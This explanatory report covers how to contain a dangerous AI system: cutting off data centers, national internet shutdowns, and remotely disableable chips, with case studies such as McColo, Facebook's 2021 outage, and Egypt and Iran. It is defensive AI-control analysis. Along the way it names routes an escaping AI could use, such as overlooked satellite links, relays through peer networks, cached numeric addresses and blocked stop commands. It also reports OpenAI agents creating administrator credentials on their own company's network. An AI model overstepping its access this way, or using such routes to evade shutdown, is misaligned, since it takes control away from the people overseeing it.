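A data center without network connections can keep computing, but the systems inside it can't act on anything outside. The site's own network staff can disconnect it in minutes. Outsiders would find this harder because a large site usually has connections through several companies, and a dangerous system may need only one. In 2008, network companies cut off McColo, a California firm that hosted servers for criminals, but it briefly got back online through another provider. Facebook accidentally disconnected itself in 2021 and took more than five hours to get back online.

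### How a site reaches the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, called autonomous systems, each identified by a number, such as 32934 for Facebook. As Martinho and Strickx explain in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce its blocks of IP addresses to its neighbors. The neighbors pass the announcements on, and routers around the world use them to build lists of possible paths. If a network withdraws an announcement and no other network offers a path to those addresses, routers elsewhere drop the traffic.

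A number after a slash indicates the size of a block of addresses, and a smaller number means a larger block. In IPv4, the older and still common address system, a /24 contains 256 addresses and a /17 contains 32,768.

A site can connect to other networks in several ways:

- Transit connects a site to the whole internet. Large sites often buy it from two or more companies, so that one failure doesn't take them offline.
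- Peering is a direct exchange of traffic between two networks, for their own customers only. At an internet exchange, one port can reach hundreds of networks. DE-CIX Frankfurt has 1,017, according to APNIC's *Peering capacity at public internet exchanges* (2026).
- A private link is a cable between two companies' routers. It may carry ordinary peering traffic or connect a firm's internal network to its cloud provider without using the internet.
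- With leased fiber, a company rents glass strands between its sites and often attaches its own equipment. The fiber's owner then has no router on the path, so it would have to unplug or cut the strand to stop the traffic.
- A satellite terminal or mobile modem carries far less, but operators often keep one for reaching their equipment when the main connections fail.

The hyperscalers have also built their own worldwide networks. *Take The Long Way Home*, by Carisimo, Weaver and colleagues, projected that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would own all or part of 25 submarine cables by 2024. Those three companies and IBM connected to other networks in 244 buildings in 2023, up from 150 in 2018. *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, by Arnold and colleagues (2020), found that the cloud providers could reach over 76% of the internet without using any of the large transit companies.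 Transit companies therefore have much less power over a hyperscaler than over a small hosting firm.

### Six ways to isolate a site

The speeds below are rough estimates and start when the holder has decided to act.

| Method | Holder | Speed | Precision | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the site's routes | Operator of the site's network | Minutes | A block of addresses, normally at least 256 | Outgoing packets and private links |
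| Shut down border routers or their ports | Operator of the site's network | Seconds to minutes | One connection or the whole site | Links that bypass those routers |
| Stop carrying the site's traffic | Each transit provider | Minutes | Everything the site sends or receives through that provider | Other transit, peering and private links |
| Disable a port at an exchange | The exchange | Minutes | All peering through that port | Transit, private links and other exchanges |
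| Discard traffic to chosen addresses | Each network that agrees to do it | Seconds to minutes | As little as one address | Outgoing packets, and traffic through other networks |
| Unplug the fiber | Whoever has access to the cables, often the colocation operator | Seconds per cable, once someone is there | One cable or the whole building | Satellite, mobile and any cable that staff missed |

Withdrawing routes removes the paths to a site, but the site's routers may still have paths out to the rest of the internet. Most connections would fail because they need replies, but a program could still send data one way to a machine set up to receive it. An operator that wants to stop data from being copied out, as well as stop remote control, therefore has to shut the border ports too.

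Blackholing, or discarding all traffic to one address, is a common defense against attacks that flood a website. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard label for requesting blackholing. The network under attack announces the victim's address with the label attached, and a neighboring network that has agreed to honor the label discards everything sent to that address. The victim goes offline, but the flood no longer clogs the connections that other customers use. Many transit providers offer this service to their customers, according to NSRC's *Remotely Triggered Blackhole Filtering between ASes Lab*.

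An outsider can't easily use the standard blackhole label against an AI system. Under the rules King and colleagues set out, a network should honor a request only if the requester has the right to announce the address. A hospital under attack from an AI agent could therefore blackhole its own address but not the agent's. A government would have to ask each network separately to set up the block, because a network that receives a blackhole announcement normally doesn't pass it on. The label also affects only traffic going to the address, so stopping traffic from it takes a different filter.

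Unplugging the fiber is the slowest method if nobody is at the site, but software can't undo it. This matters if the dangerous system has taken over the routers and could restore any connection that staff had closed by command. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created administrator credentials on the company's own network, so a system with some control over its surroundings is a realistic concern. Staff also need an accurate cable plan, since fiber often enters a large building at two or more points.

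The required speed depends on what the system is trying to send. Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which is enough for a trillion numbers stored at one byte each. The time to copy them out at full speed would be:

| Connection | Speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Large exchange or transit port | 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| Smaller business connection | 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
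| Satellite terminal, sending | 20 megabits per second | About 4.6 days |

Real transfers would be slower, partly because the storage at either end may not keep up. But if a system has already begun to copy its weights over a fast port, isolation will probably come too late. Sending a whole copy through a forgotten satellite terminal would take days, which gives operators time to find the terminal. The terminal is a more immediate problem if the system is only sending instructions to programs elsewhere, because those may be a few lines of text.

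### Why hyperscalers' addresses are a bad target

Ordinary routing isn't precise enough for the world's networks to cut off a single dangerous system at Amazon, even if its IP address is known. Networks usually reject announcements for IPv4 blocks smaller than a /24, as King and colleagues note, and Carisimo and colleagues found that Google, Amazon and IBM state this in their peering policies. The smallest block that Amazon could withdraw from the internet as a whole therefore has 256 addresses, which a cloud provider may have assigned to 256 different customers.

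Many blocks are much larger than that. The *Amazon.com* entry in PeeringDB, a directory where networks describe themselves, lists about 16,000 IPv4 blocks and 8,000 in the newer IPv6 system. A single address can also serve many customers if it belongs to a shared service. Withdrawing a block could therefore take down shops, hospitals and government offices that have nothing to do with the AI system. Meanwhile, the system's owner, or an agent with the owner's credentials, could request a new address from a different block.

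Outsiders also can't isolate one hyperscale data center by closing a few nearby connections. Traffic can enter the company's network in another city and reach the building over the company's own fiber. Hernández, in *Public Peering Remains Important in the Hyperscale Era*, counts the exchanges where the largest networks have ports:

| Company | Exchanges | Ports | Total port capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
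| Amazon | 263 | 335 | 51.2 terabits per second |
| Microsoft | 210 | 374 | 39.0 terabits per second |
| Google | 179 | 322 | 29.9 terabits per second |

These counts leave out private links. According to RIPE Labs' *Peering market at a glance*, people in the industry often argue that traffic is moving from exchanges to such links. If they are right, exchanges will control a shrinking share of the paths.

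The hyperscaler can isolate the customer's machines through its control plane, or disconnect one building from its backbone. Disconnecting a building affects every customer in it, but is still far more precise than anything the outside networks could do.

### A site that six companies connect

Consider a smaller site with three transit providers, ports at two exchanges and one private link to another company. Its operator refuses to disconnect it. Six parties then have to act: the three transit providers, the two exchanges and the company at the other end of the private link. If each complies in time with a probability of 0.95, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all six do so is:

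0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.74

Even though each of the six companies is very likely to cooperate, about one attempt in four leaves a path to the internet open. With 14 companies, the chance of closing every path would fall below half. To raise that chance to 95% with six companies, each would have to be more than 99% reliable.

The assumption that the companies fail independently is questionable, because they might all receive the same court order and consult lawyers with the same doubts about it. But this has a limited effect on the result. If each company fails 5% of the time, the chance of complete isolation must be between 0.70, when no two ever fail together, and 0.95, when they always fail together.

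Finding one party that can close all six paths would help more. The company that runs the building may be able to unplug every cable. If it had a 50% chance of acting in time, independently of the others, trying both approaches would raise the probability of success to about 87%.

How much access remains after an incomplete cut depends on which path was missed. If one transit provider fails to act, the whole internet remains reachable, because BGP automatically moves the traffic onto that provider's path. If an exchange fails to act, the site can still reach the networks it peers with there, and those networks' customers. The private link leads to only one company, but if that company sells cloud services, an agent could rent a machine there and use it to relay messages. Whoever coordinates the cut should ask for all six disconnections to happen at the same moment, because the first one may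 alert the system.

Someone first has to identify the six parties. Public routing data will usually reveal the transit providers, but a private link may not show up. Directories also have gaps. When Carisimo and colleagues checked PeeringDB for networks that appeared to connect to a cloud provider on another continent, about 16% of the cases had no entry, and another 24% had an entry that didn't disclose any location. They also found that over 20% of the networks they studied connected to a cloud provider at least 6,700 kilometers farther away than necessary, so a company that has to act may well be in another country.

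The disconnection of Bitcanal, a Portuguese network company, shows how long the process can take without an agreed procedure. For years, Bitcanal announced blocks of addresses that belonged to others, which spammers can use to evade blocklists. Doug Madory, who analyzed internet routing at Oracle, describes the case in APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018). On June 25, 2018, a researcher published evidence on a mailing list for network operators. The transit providers GTT and Cogent then dropped Bitcanal. It reappeared through the Belgian company BICS, which kept it for only a few days, according to Paseka's *AS3266* (2018). The big exchanges in London and Amsterdam removed it in early July. Hurricane Electric ended its peering on July 9, and the Portuguese transit provider IP Telecom dropped Bitcanal the next day.

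This took 15 days, and a port at a Spanish exchange still seemed to be working at the end. Bitcanal had connections at eight or nine exchanges and dozens of peers, according to The Daily Swig's *Inside the Bitcanal takedown*. Several exchanges had no traffic or routing records to check the accusations against. The Frankfurt exchange had reportedly removed Bitcanal the year before, and Madory suggests that other exchanges might have acted sooner if more people had known. An AI emergency would presumably get more attention than address theft, but companies would still want evidence before cutting off a customer. The site might find a new provider while they looked for it.

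### McColo, 2008

McColo was an easier target. It ran servers in a San Jose office tower and had only two transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Its customers included the operators of several large botnets, groups of infected computers that take orders from control servers. Most of the infected computers were in homes and offices elsewhere, but many of the control servers were at McColo.

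Security researchers had complained about McColo for years. On Monday, November 10, the Washington Post sent McColo's transit providers evidence that its reporter Brian Krebs had gathered from several of these researchers. One of the providers, Hurricane Electric, looked into it and ended all its connections to McColo within an hour, its marketing director told the Post, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* (2008). Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reports that the email security company IronPort saw McColo go offline on Tuesday at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time.

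Worldwide spam immediately fell by two thirds, according to *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009), which draws on IronPort's measurements. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts the drop at about 60% and reports other estimates ranging from 5% to 90%. Some of the low figures probably came from firms that counted spam only after their filters had removed most of it.

Nobody had cleaned the infected computers, however. Researchers at the security company FireEye saw nearly 93,000 machines from one botnet, Srizbi, still trying to contact their control servers at McColo. Similarly, AI agents' software on outside machines would remain there if their model were disconnected, and it could resume work if it reached another copy of the model.

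On Saturday, November 15, McColo came back online. Spamhaus reports that McColo had found a bandwidth reseller, which connected it to the Swedish carrier TeliaSonera's equipment in San Jose, but a summary on the Computer Crime Research Center's website attributes the connection to an old agreement between McColo and TeliaSonera. TeliaSonera quickly cut McColo off after complaints, according to *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet* (Kirk, 2008).

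The connection lasted only a few hours, but in that time infected machines began sending spam again and the botnets' operators moved data to Russian servers. According to eWeek's *McColo shutdown strands tons of zombies*, FireEye thought that thousands of computers in a botnet called Rustock had probably received instructions to use a new control server in Russia. In an AI emergency, a few hours on a fast connection could be enough to copy a model's weights many times over.

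The organizers had persuaded both of McColo's existing providers to disconnect it, which would have been complete success in the six-party example, but they had no way to stop a third company from connecting it. A government that isolates a site would therefore also have to warn other carriers, and probably guard the building so that nobody could attach a new cable.

Reactor Mailer, the spam service behind Srizbi, needed about two weeks to set up new control servers in Estonia. By early February 2009, spam had returned to its earlier level. Later that month, Microsoft added Srizbi to the malware removal tool distributed with Windows updates, and the tool removed nearly all the infections within weeks. Stern concludes that disconnecting the control servers had only a brief effect, and recommends continuing to combine disconnection with malware removal. Disconnecting McColo reduced spam for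 two or three months, which would have been very useful if the cleanup had been ready to start the same week.

### Facebook, October 4, 2021

In its outage, Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to check the available capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centers. The command instead took down every backbone connection. A program that should have blocked it had a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

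This set off an automatic safeguard. Facebook's domain name servers, which give out its IP addresses, are in smaller facilities away from the main data centers. If these servers can't reach the data centers, they withdraw their own BGP announcements, because the fault would normally be local and servers elsewhere would take over. This time every location lost contact, so all the servers withdrew their announcements and nobody could reach them, even though they still worked.

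Martinho and Strickx, who worked at the internet company Cloudflare, observed the outage from outside Facebook. They saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and facebook.com stopped working about ten minutes later. At 15:51, Cloudflare opened an incident because its staff thought their own system might be at fault. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were all down, and apps and people kept retrying, so domain name services around the world received 30 times more queries than usual.

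Some of Facebook's routes never disappeared. Routers had lost the route to a /23 block of 512 addresses that the name servers used, but they still had a route to a /17 block that included the same addresses, so packets could in principle still travel toward Facebook. Someone who wants to isolate a site by withdrawing routes therefore has to withdraw the routes to every larger block that includes any of the site's addresses. Losing the domain name wouldn't be enough either, since an agent can contact a machine directly by its numerical address.

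Facebook needed more than five hours to reconnect because its engineers had lost their usual tools. They couldn't log in over the ordinary network, and their out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for such failures, was down too. Many internal programs also depended on the missing domain names. The company had to send people to the data centers, where security measures slowed their entry and their work on the equipment. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* reports that the card-key system had also stopped working.

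At around 21:00 UTC, Cloudflare saw Facebook's announcements begin to return, and by 21:28 the company seemed to be back on the internet. Engineers restored services gradually because individual data centers were using tens of megawatts less than usual, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical equipment and caused new crashes. Facebook had practiced recovering from the loss of a whole region, which helped, but had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

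The internet engineer Geoff Huston recommends in APNIC's *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (2021) that the control network be completely separate from the one that serves customers, with its own infrastructure, routes and domain names. Staff could then still inspect and stop machines after the data center's main connections were cut in an emergency. But an AI system that had stolen administrator credentials could also use the control network to get out. It would be safer to keep that network physically disconnected from the accelerators' controllers until staff needed it, and to allow access only from a guarded room on site.

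### What happens inside an isolated site

Once every path is closed, an AI system can no longer attack other computers, receive instructions or copy itself elsewhere. Outside users also lose access to it. The machines stay on, and a training run entirely within the site can continue. An agent whose model and tools are both inside can also keep running, although anything it tries to do on the internet will fail.

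Scripts and stolen passwords that the AI system has left outside the data center will still work after the disconnection, as they would after a developer withdraws its model. If the model's weights have already been copied elsewhere, that copy needs a separate response.

For investigators, the main advantage of disconnecting a data center rather than suddenly cutting its power is that the machines keep the contents of their memory, which may include keys that exist nowhere else. Investigators can copy the memory before anyone turns off the racks, but they should work quickly because a running system may delete logs or overwrite files. They could reduce this risk by pausing the agents' processes or by cutting the links between the accelerators and the storage servers.

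Isolation also makes a later power cut safer, because the system can't communicate with the outside while it runs on backup power. Staff can then copy the evidence and shut down the racks in an orderly way.

The evidence also needs physical protection. Spamhaus assumed that disconnecting McColo had disrupted any police investigations into its customers. Stern mentions an unconfirmed rumor that the company behind Reactor Mailer later got its servers back from the building.

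## Shutting down larger parts of the internet

No government or company can switch off the whole internet, but some governments can cut off their own country. Egypt lost most of its routes within about 20 minutes in January 2011, and Iran kept nearly all of its people offline for 87 days in 2026. Both governments controlled the few gateways that carried traffic across their borders. The United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing, has no comparable set of gateways.

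A shutdown on this scale is worth considering only if a dangerous system is running on very many machines, or on machines that nobody can identify. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. Three of the options would shut down the internet by disrupting its routes, its domain names or its physical connections. Vermeer also considers using the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, which he finds too uncertain and destructive, and using specialized AI programs to crowd out or delete the rogue system, which he finds speculative.

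Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, coordinating that work without the internet.

### Withdrawing routes worldwide

The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet through free peering with one another. If all of them withdrew their BGP announcements at once, Vermeer expects that nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. They could instead reject all new routes and ignore their neighbors' withdrawals, so that traffic kept following paths that no longer worked. Ignored withdrawals contributed to a major accidental outage in 2020.

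The US government would need to control nearly all Tier 1 networks at the same time. There is no official list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United States. Other networks' monitoring systems would detect the sudden change and might automatically reverse or filter it. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

Another problem is that the hyperscalers have their own connections, which bypass the large transit companies. An AI running in one of their data centers might therefore lose less access than a hospital that depends on a single transit provider.

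Vermeer also looks for a central point of failure in the certificates that some networks use to check routes. Five regional registries, which allocate internet addresses, are at the top of this system. Someone who controlled them could in theory invalidate the certificates of many large networks. But this would affect only the few networks that use BGPSec, the strictest form of checking. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing security initiative, only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version. The survey wasn't representative, but people who join such an initiative are probably more interested in BGPSec than most.

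Cogent and Lumen, two American carriers usually counted among the Tier 1 networks, withdrew from Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Cogent began cutting off its Russian customers on March 4, citing sanctions and the security situation. Lumen announced its withdrawal a few days later because of security risks inside Russia. Their customers included Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled operator. No government had ordered either company to disconnect the country.

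Russia had no nationwide outage because its big operators also had connections through other foreign carriers, and BGP moved traffic to those. The withdrawals presumably reduced Russia's spare capacity, but the lack of a nationwide outage supports Vermeer's view that nearly all the major carriers would have to act together.

### Turning off the domain name system

To find a website whose name ends in .com, a computer queries a resolver, a server that often belongs to its internet provider. The resolver queries a root server to find the servers for .com, and those direct it to the website's own name servers. The resolver then stores the answers for a while so that it doesn't have to repeat the queries.

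Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers, which in practice consist of nearly 2,000 installations worldwide. If every operator switched its servers off or set them to return false answers, people would gradually lose the ability to reach websites by name. Vermeer thinks this might be more feasible than withdrawing routes, because nine of the operators are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

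The effect would be delayed because resolvers would keep using their stored answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Network administrators can also keep their own copies of the root servers' file, which would keep lookups working longer for their users.

Many of today's AI agents would not work properly without domain names because they use ordinary web services, but a system that expected a shutdown could save the numerical addresses of the machines it needed. Most people don't know the numerical addresses of the services they use, so those coordinating a response could lose their tools while the AI kept its connections.

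On February 28, 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru, and to shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN is a California nonprofit that coordinates the contents of the file used by the domain name system's root servers. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on March 2, saying that ICANN's mission did not extend to imposing sanctions or restricting access to parts of the internet. The regional registry for Europe, one of the five that Vermeer discusses, turned down a related request about Russian internet addresses.

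Removing .ru would have made many Russian websites hard to find, but it would not have disconnected their servers. ICANN might respond differently to an AI that threatened everyone than to one side's request in a war. Still, a government that wants to use the root servers in an emergency would need an agreement with their operators, or the legal power to compel them, in advance.

### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

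Vermeer's third option is to unplug the equipment that links networks. A program could not reverse this, but there is far too much equipment to unplug. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active internet exchanges, and there are over 600 active or planned submarine cables. According to Vermeer, thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to disconnect cables, and nearly every country would have to agree.

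He suggests that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. But turning off an exchange's own switches would leave the private links in the same building working. Cutting the building's power would stop both, but only after the backup power ran out.

Vermeer expects even the loss of every internet exchange to slow traffic without stopping it. The slowdown would hinder an AI trying to copy its weights more than one only sending short instructions.

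Submarine cables carry more than 99% of intercontinental internet traffic, so disabling them would be a more effective way to cut links between continents. A cable's operator can turn off the transmission equipment where the cable comes ashore and turn it on again later. If someone cuts the cable at sea, a repair ship has to fix it. Disabling cables would isolate an island much more easily than a country with fiber running across its land borders, and satellite links would remain in either case.

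Damage to a single cable route often disrupts the internet less than the route's location suggests. In 2026, an officer of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened the cables under the Strait of Hormuz. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) reports that five active cable segments pass through the strait and carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth, according to the International Cable Protection Committee. Damage to them would mainly affect the region.

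### What happened in Egypt and Iran

National shutdowns are the best evidence of how these methods work in practice. Both governments wanted to silence people rather than stop computers, but they had to solve the same technical problem.

| Start of shutdown | Main method | Time to take effect | Measured loss | Time until wider access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 27, 2011 | Withdrawing routes | About 20 minutes for the main wave | Visible IPv4 address blocks fell from 2,928 to 176 | More than five days |
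| Iran, January 8, 2026 | Filtering traffic | Over two hours | Nearly all traffic, although about 98% of IPv4 address space stayed visible | 19 days |
| Iran, February 28, 2026 | Filtering traffic | Nearly five hours, with most traffic lost at the start | More than 99% of traffic | 87 days |

*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed the Egyptian shutdown from routing records. The first small losses came at 20:24 UTC on January 27, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. From 22:12, roughly 2,500 blocks of addresses disappeared within 20 minutes. The monitoring company Renesys counted about 3,500 withdrawn routes, according to LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011), so the number depends on the method.

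One provider, which CircleID (2011) identified as Noor Data Networks, initially kept all its routes. People speculated that the government had spared it because it served the Egyptian stock exchange and major banks. Noor's 83 routes disappeared almost simultaneously on January 31. According to Renesys's report, reproduced in Infowarrior's *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*, fiber routes between Europe and Asia that passed through Egypt appeared to be unaffected. A government can evidently isolate its own population without cutting the cables that cross its territory.

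The shutdown also made Egypt's Arabic-script domain unavailable because the Egyptian telecommunications regulator operated it, according to a message in NANOG's *Connectivity status for Egypt* (2011).

During Egypt's shutdown, some computers infected with the Conficker worm kept sending packets abroad to find new computers to infect, partly because some networks could still send traffic out. Computers in a separate botnet seem to have lost contact with their controller. When Egypt reconnected, they joined a worldwide scan that the botnet had begun during the shutdown. An AI agent that depends on a model abroad would probably lose contact in the same way, while a program that carried its own instructions could keep sending traffic.

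Iran used a different method in its January 2026 shutdown, which Madory, now at the network monitoring company Kentik, describes in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026). At 11:42 UTC on January 8, the state telecom company TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes, which carried less than 1% of Iran's traffic. Traffic over IPv4 began to collapse at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. But nearly all the IPv4 routes remained visible, so filters must have been blocking the traffic itself. Filterwatch (2026) reports that the shutdown also disrupted domestic networks and phone services.

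The second shutdown began within hours of American and Israeli airstrikes on February 28. Most traffic disappeared at 07:06 UTC and more at 11:47 (Madory 2026, *Internet and Airstrikes*). Partial service returned on May 26, when traffic peaked at 40% of the year's highest level (Cloudflare 2026).

Filtering let Iran give selected users full access while blocking everyone else, which would have been impossible if it had withdrawn all the routes. In an AI emergency, a government could use the same method to keep hospitals and power companies online. But Iranians shared their approved connections, and an AI agent could use stolen credentials to get through one. Iran also needed years to develop this ability. It was already building a separate national network in 2012, but first blocked traffic nationwide without withdrawing routes in June 2025.

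Some people got around the filters by satellite. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had operated in Iran without a license for more than three years. In November 2025, a United Nations radio regulation board urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration, to have the service disabled there. The board could not enforce its request, and Starlink kept operating in Iran. The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* reports that an Iranian official later said the country had disabled terminals during the January protests, but he didn't explain how.

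Iran's government acknowledged that the shutdowns caused losses of tens of millions of dollars a day, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026). Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* reports that First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref later said banning technology did not work and compared the shutdowns to closing a highway because one driver had broken the law. Aref belongs to the reformist camp, which has political reasons to oppose the restrictions, but his comparison also fairly describes shutting down a country's internet to stop one AI system.

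### Why the number of gateways matters

In Egypt, a few large companies provided nearly all international connections. Most submarine cable circuits led to one facility, the Ramses Exchange, which housed the state telecom company's main connections and the region's largest internet exchange. Iran had two international gateways, TIC and a smaller research network, and TIC handled the vast majority of traffic. Other providers in these countries could have their own customers and equipment but still depend on a gateway to reach networks abroad.

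The United States has thousands of separately managed networks. Many have their own foreign connections, and some companies own cables. Suppose that 1,000 networks had to close their foreign links and that each complied with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The probability that all of them complied would be:

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

If two gateways each had only a 95% chance of complying, the chance of success would be about 90%. The American government would also have to identify the networks and deliver enforceable orders to private companies, whereas the Iranian government could instruct a company it already controlled. China is closer to Iran in this respect, despite its size, because the state runs its gateways.

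Shutting down internet connections at the American border would do little to stop an AI already running inside the country, since machines there could still communicate with one another. A border shutdown would be more useful to a country with few accelerators of its own, because agents there would lose access to models running abroad.

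## Chips that could be disabled remotely

Engineers have proposed AI chips that would stop when they received a signed command, or stop by themselves unless someone kept renewing their permission to run. Nvidia says its GPUs have no such feature. With it, an authority could stop a chip without finding the building or needing the owner's help, which is hard to do any other way. But chips already in use would mostly lack the feature, and whoever held the keys could shut down other people's computers. The chip security bill before the US Congress is about smuggling and would not require a way to disable chips.

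### What today's accelerators can already do

An accelerator's firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the chip stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. When the chip starts, it loads the firmware only if the signature is valid, a check called secure boot. Many chips also reject older versions of their firmware, so an owner can't reinstall one with a known flaw.

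A chip can also prove its identity to a remote computer, a process called attestation. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into every data center GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The GPU can sign reports about itself, and a remote computer can check that they came from a genuine chip. A developer could withhold the decryption key for its model weights from any chip that fails this check. That would prevent new copies of the model from starting on that chip, but it wouldn't stop a copy already loaded.

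Nvidia has built a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, on these features. A program on the customer's server collects each GPU's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, and sends the signed readings to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the program as open source and read-only, so it can't stop a chip.

Most of the parts for a remote-disable feature exist. The missing parts are firmware or circuits that let a chip run only with permission, and an organization to grant it. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described such a scheme in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The chips would need a valid "operating license" to work. According to Axios, CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but would need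 hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

### A stop command

Both of the main designs rely on a security module, a small protected part of the accelerator that stores keys and can halt the rest of the chip. With a stop command, the process could work like this:

1. The authority writes a message that names one chip or a group of chips and orders them to stop. It adds a serial number higher than that of any earlier command, so that nobody can confuse the chip by sending an old message again.
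2. The authority signs the message with its secret key and sends it over the internet to the server that contains the chip.
3. The server passes the message to the security module, which checks the signature and the serial number.
4. The module halts the chip and records the order in memory that survives a loss of power, so restarting the server doesn't cancel it.
5. The module sends back a signed confirmation. The chip stays off until the authority signs a command to resume.

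If the message gets through, all of this could take seconds. The authority could stop a single chip or millions, and the signed confirmations would show which ones had stopped.

A remote stop command works only if it reaches the chip. An owner who wants to keep the chip running can disconnect it from the internet or program the server to discard the command, and an AI system that has taken over the server could do the same. The authority would then receive no confirmation, but it couldn't tell whether the command had been deliberately blocked, the connection had failed or the chip was sitting unused in a warehouse. A stop command is therefore most useful when the chip's owner is willing to help but slow to act, although that owner could also turn the machine off.

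### A license that runs out

A license solves the delivery problem by making the chip stop if it hears nothing. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, calls one version "offline licensing", because the chip needs no permanent connection to whoever issues the license. The steps are roughly these:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores the issuer's public key in its security module.
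2. When the chip needs a license, the module generates a random number and the owner sends it to the issuer along with the chip's identity. If the chip is offline, someone can carry the request out on a memory stick.
3. The issuer checks its records and decides whether this chip should keep running. If so, it signs a license that contains the chip's identity, the random number and an allowance.
4. The module checks the signature and both numbers. A license for another chip won't work, and neither will an old license for the same chip, because the random number is different each time.
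5. A counter in the module uses up the allowance as the chip runs. It has to survive a loss of power, or the owner could reset it by restarting the machine.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new license.

The allowance can be an amount of time or an amount of computing. An expiry date is a poor choice, because accelerators generally get the date from the server, which the owner controls. Counting calculations avoids this problem, but an allowance for 24 hours at full speed would then last two days at half speed. Machines that answer users' requests are often partly idle, so for an emergency halt it would be better to count ticks of the chip's internal clock while the power is on.

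The designers also have to decide whether the module should make a chip refuse new jobs, slow down or interrupt work in progress. A chip that only refuses new jobs could keep serving a model for weeks, since the software that answers requests may count as one long job. Slowing the chip would still leave the dangerous system running. In an emergency, the module would need to interrupt work in progress, preferably while keeping the memory powered so that investigators could examine it.

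The cheaper of James Petrie's two designs for a licensing system, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024), needs only new firmware. It would work on chips that verify their firmware, block older versions and have secure memory that survives a loss of power. Based on public documents, Petrie wrote that Nvidia's H100 appears to have all of these features, and he thought existing chips could support licensing within a year. Someone with the right equipment could still attack the hardware, although repeating the attack on thousands of chips might be difficult.

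*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design for new chips that scatters thousands of small security blocks through each accelerator, each of which checks the license independently. An attacker would have to find and disable a very large number of these blocks, whereas one successful modification could defeat a single security module. The blocks use standard circuit components, so chip factories wouldn't need new manufacturing methods, but the design is still on paper and some way from being a tested product.

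Petrie, Aarne and two other researchers proposed a more ambitious system in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would add a separate processor to monitor the accelerator and seal both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could enforce rules about which models may run or how much computing a training run may use, and the rules could change later. This would make a halt more precise. The issuer of an ordinary license can tell only which chip is requesting it, so if the issuer doesn't know where a dangerous model is running, it has to stop many harmless chips too.

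Many of these proposals are aimed at training, so they are poorly suited to an emergency involving a finished model. Kulp and colleagues' other mechanism, for example, lets a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody can assemble smuggled ones into a large cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests hardware that shuts down large clusters if they exceed a threshold, and mentions 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. That is the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, over 500 times that of the single rack of Blackwell chips that may be enough to run a model. A lower threshold would cover more of the machines that run models, but also much more ordinary computing.

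### How long a halt would take

Suppose every license lasts for a time T and chips renew only when their licenses run out. Chips will renew at different times, so when the issuer stops renewing licenses, the time left on them will be spread evenly between zero and T. The average chip will then stop after T/2 and the last one after T.

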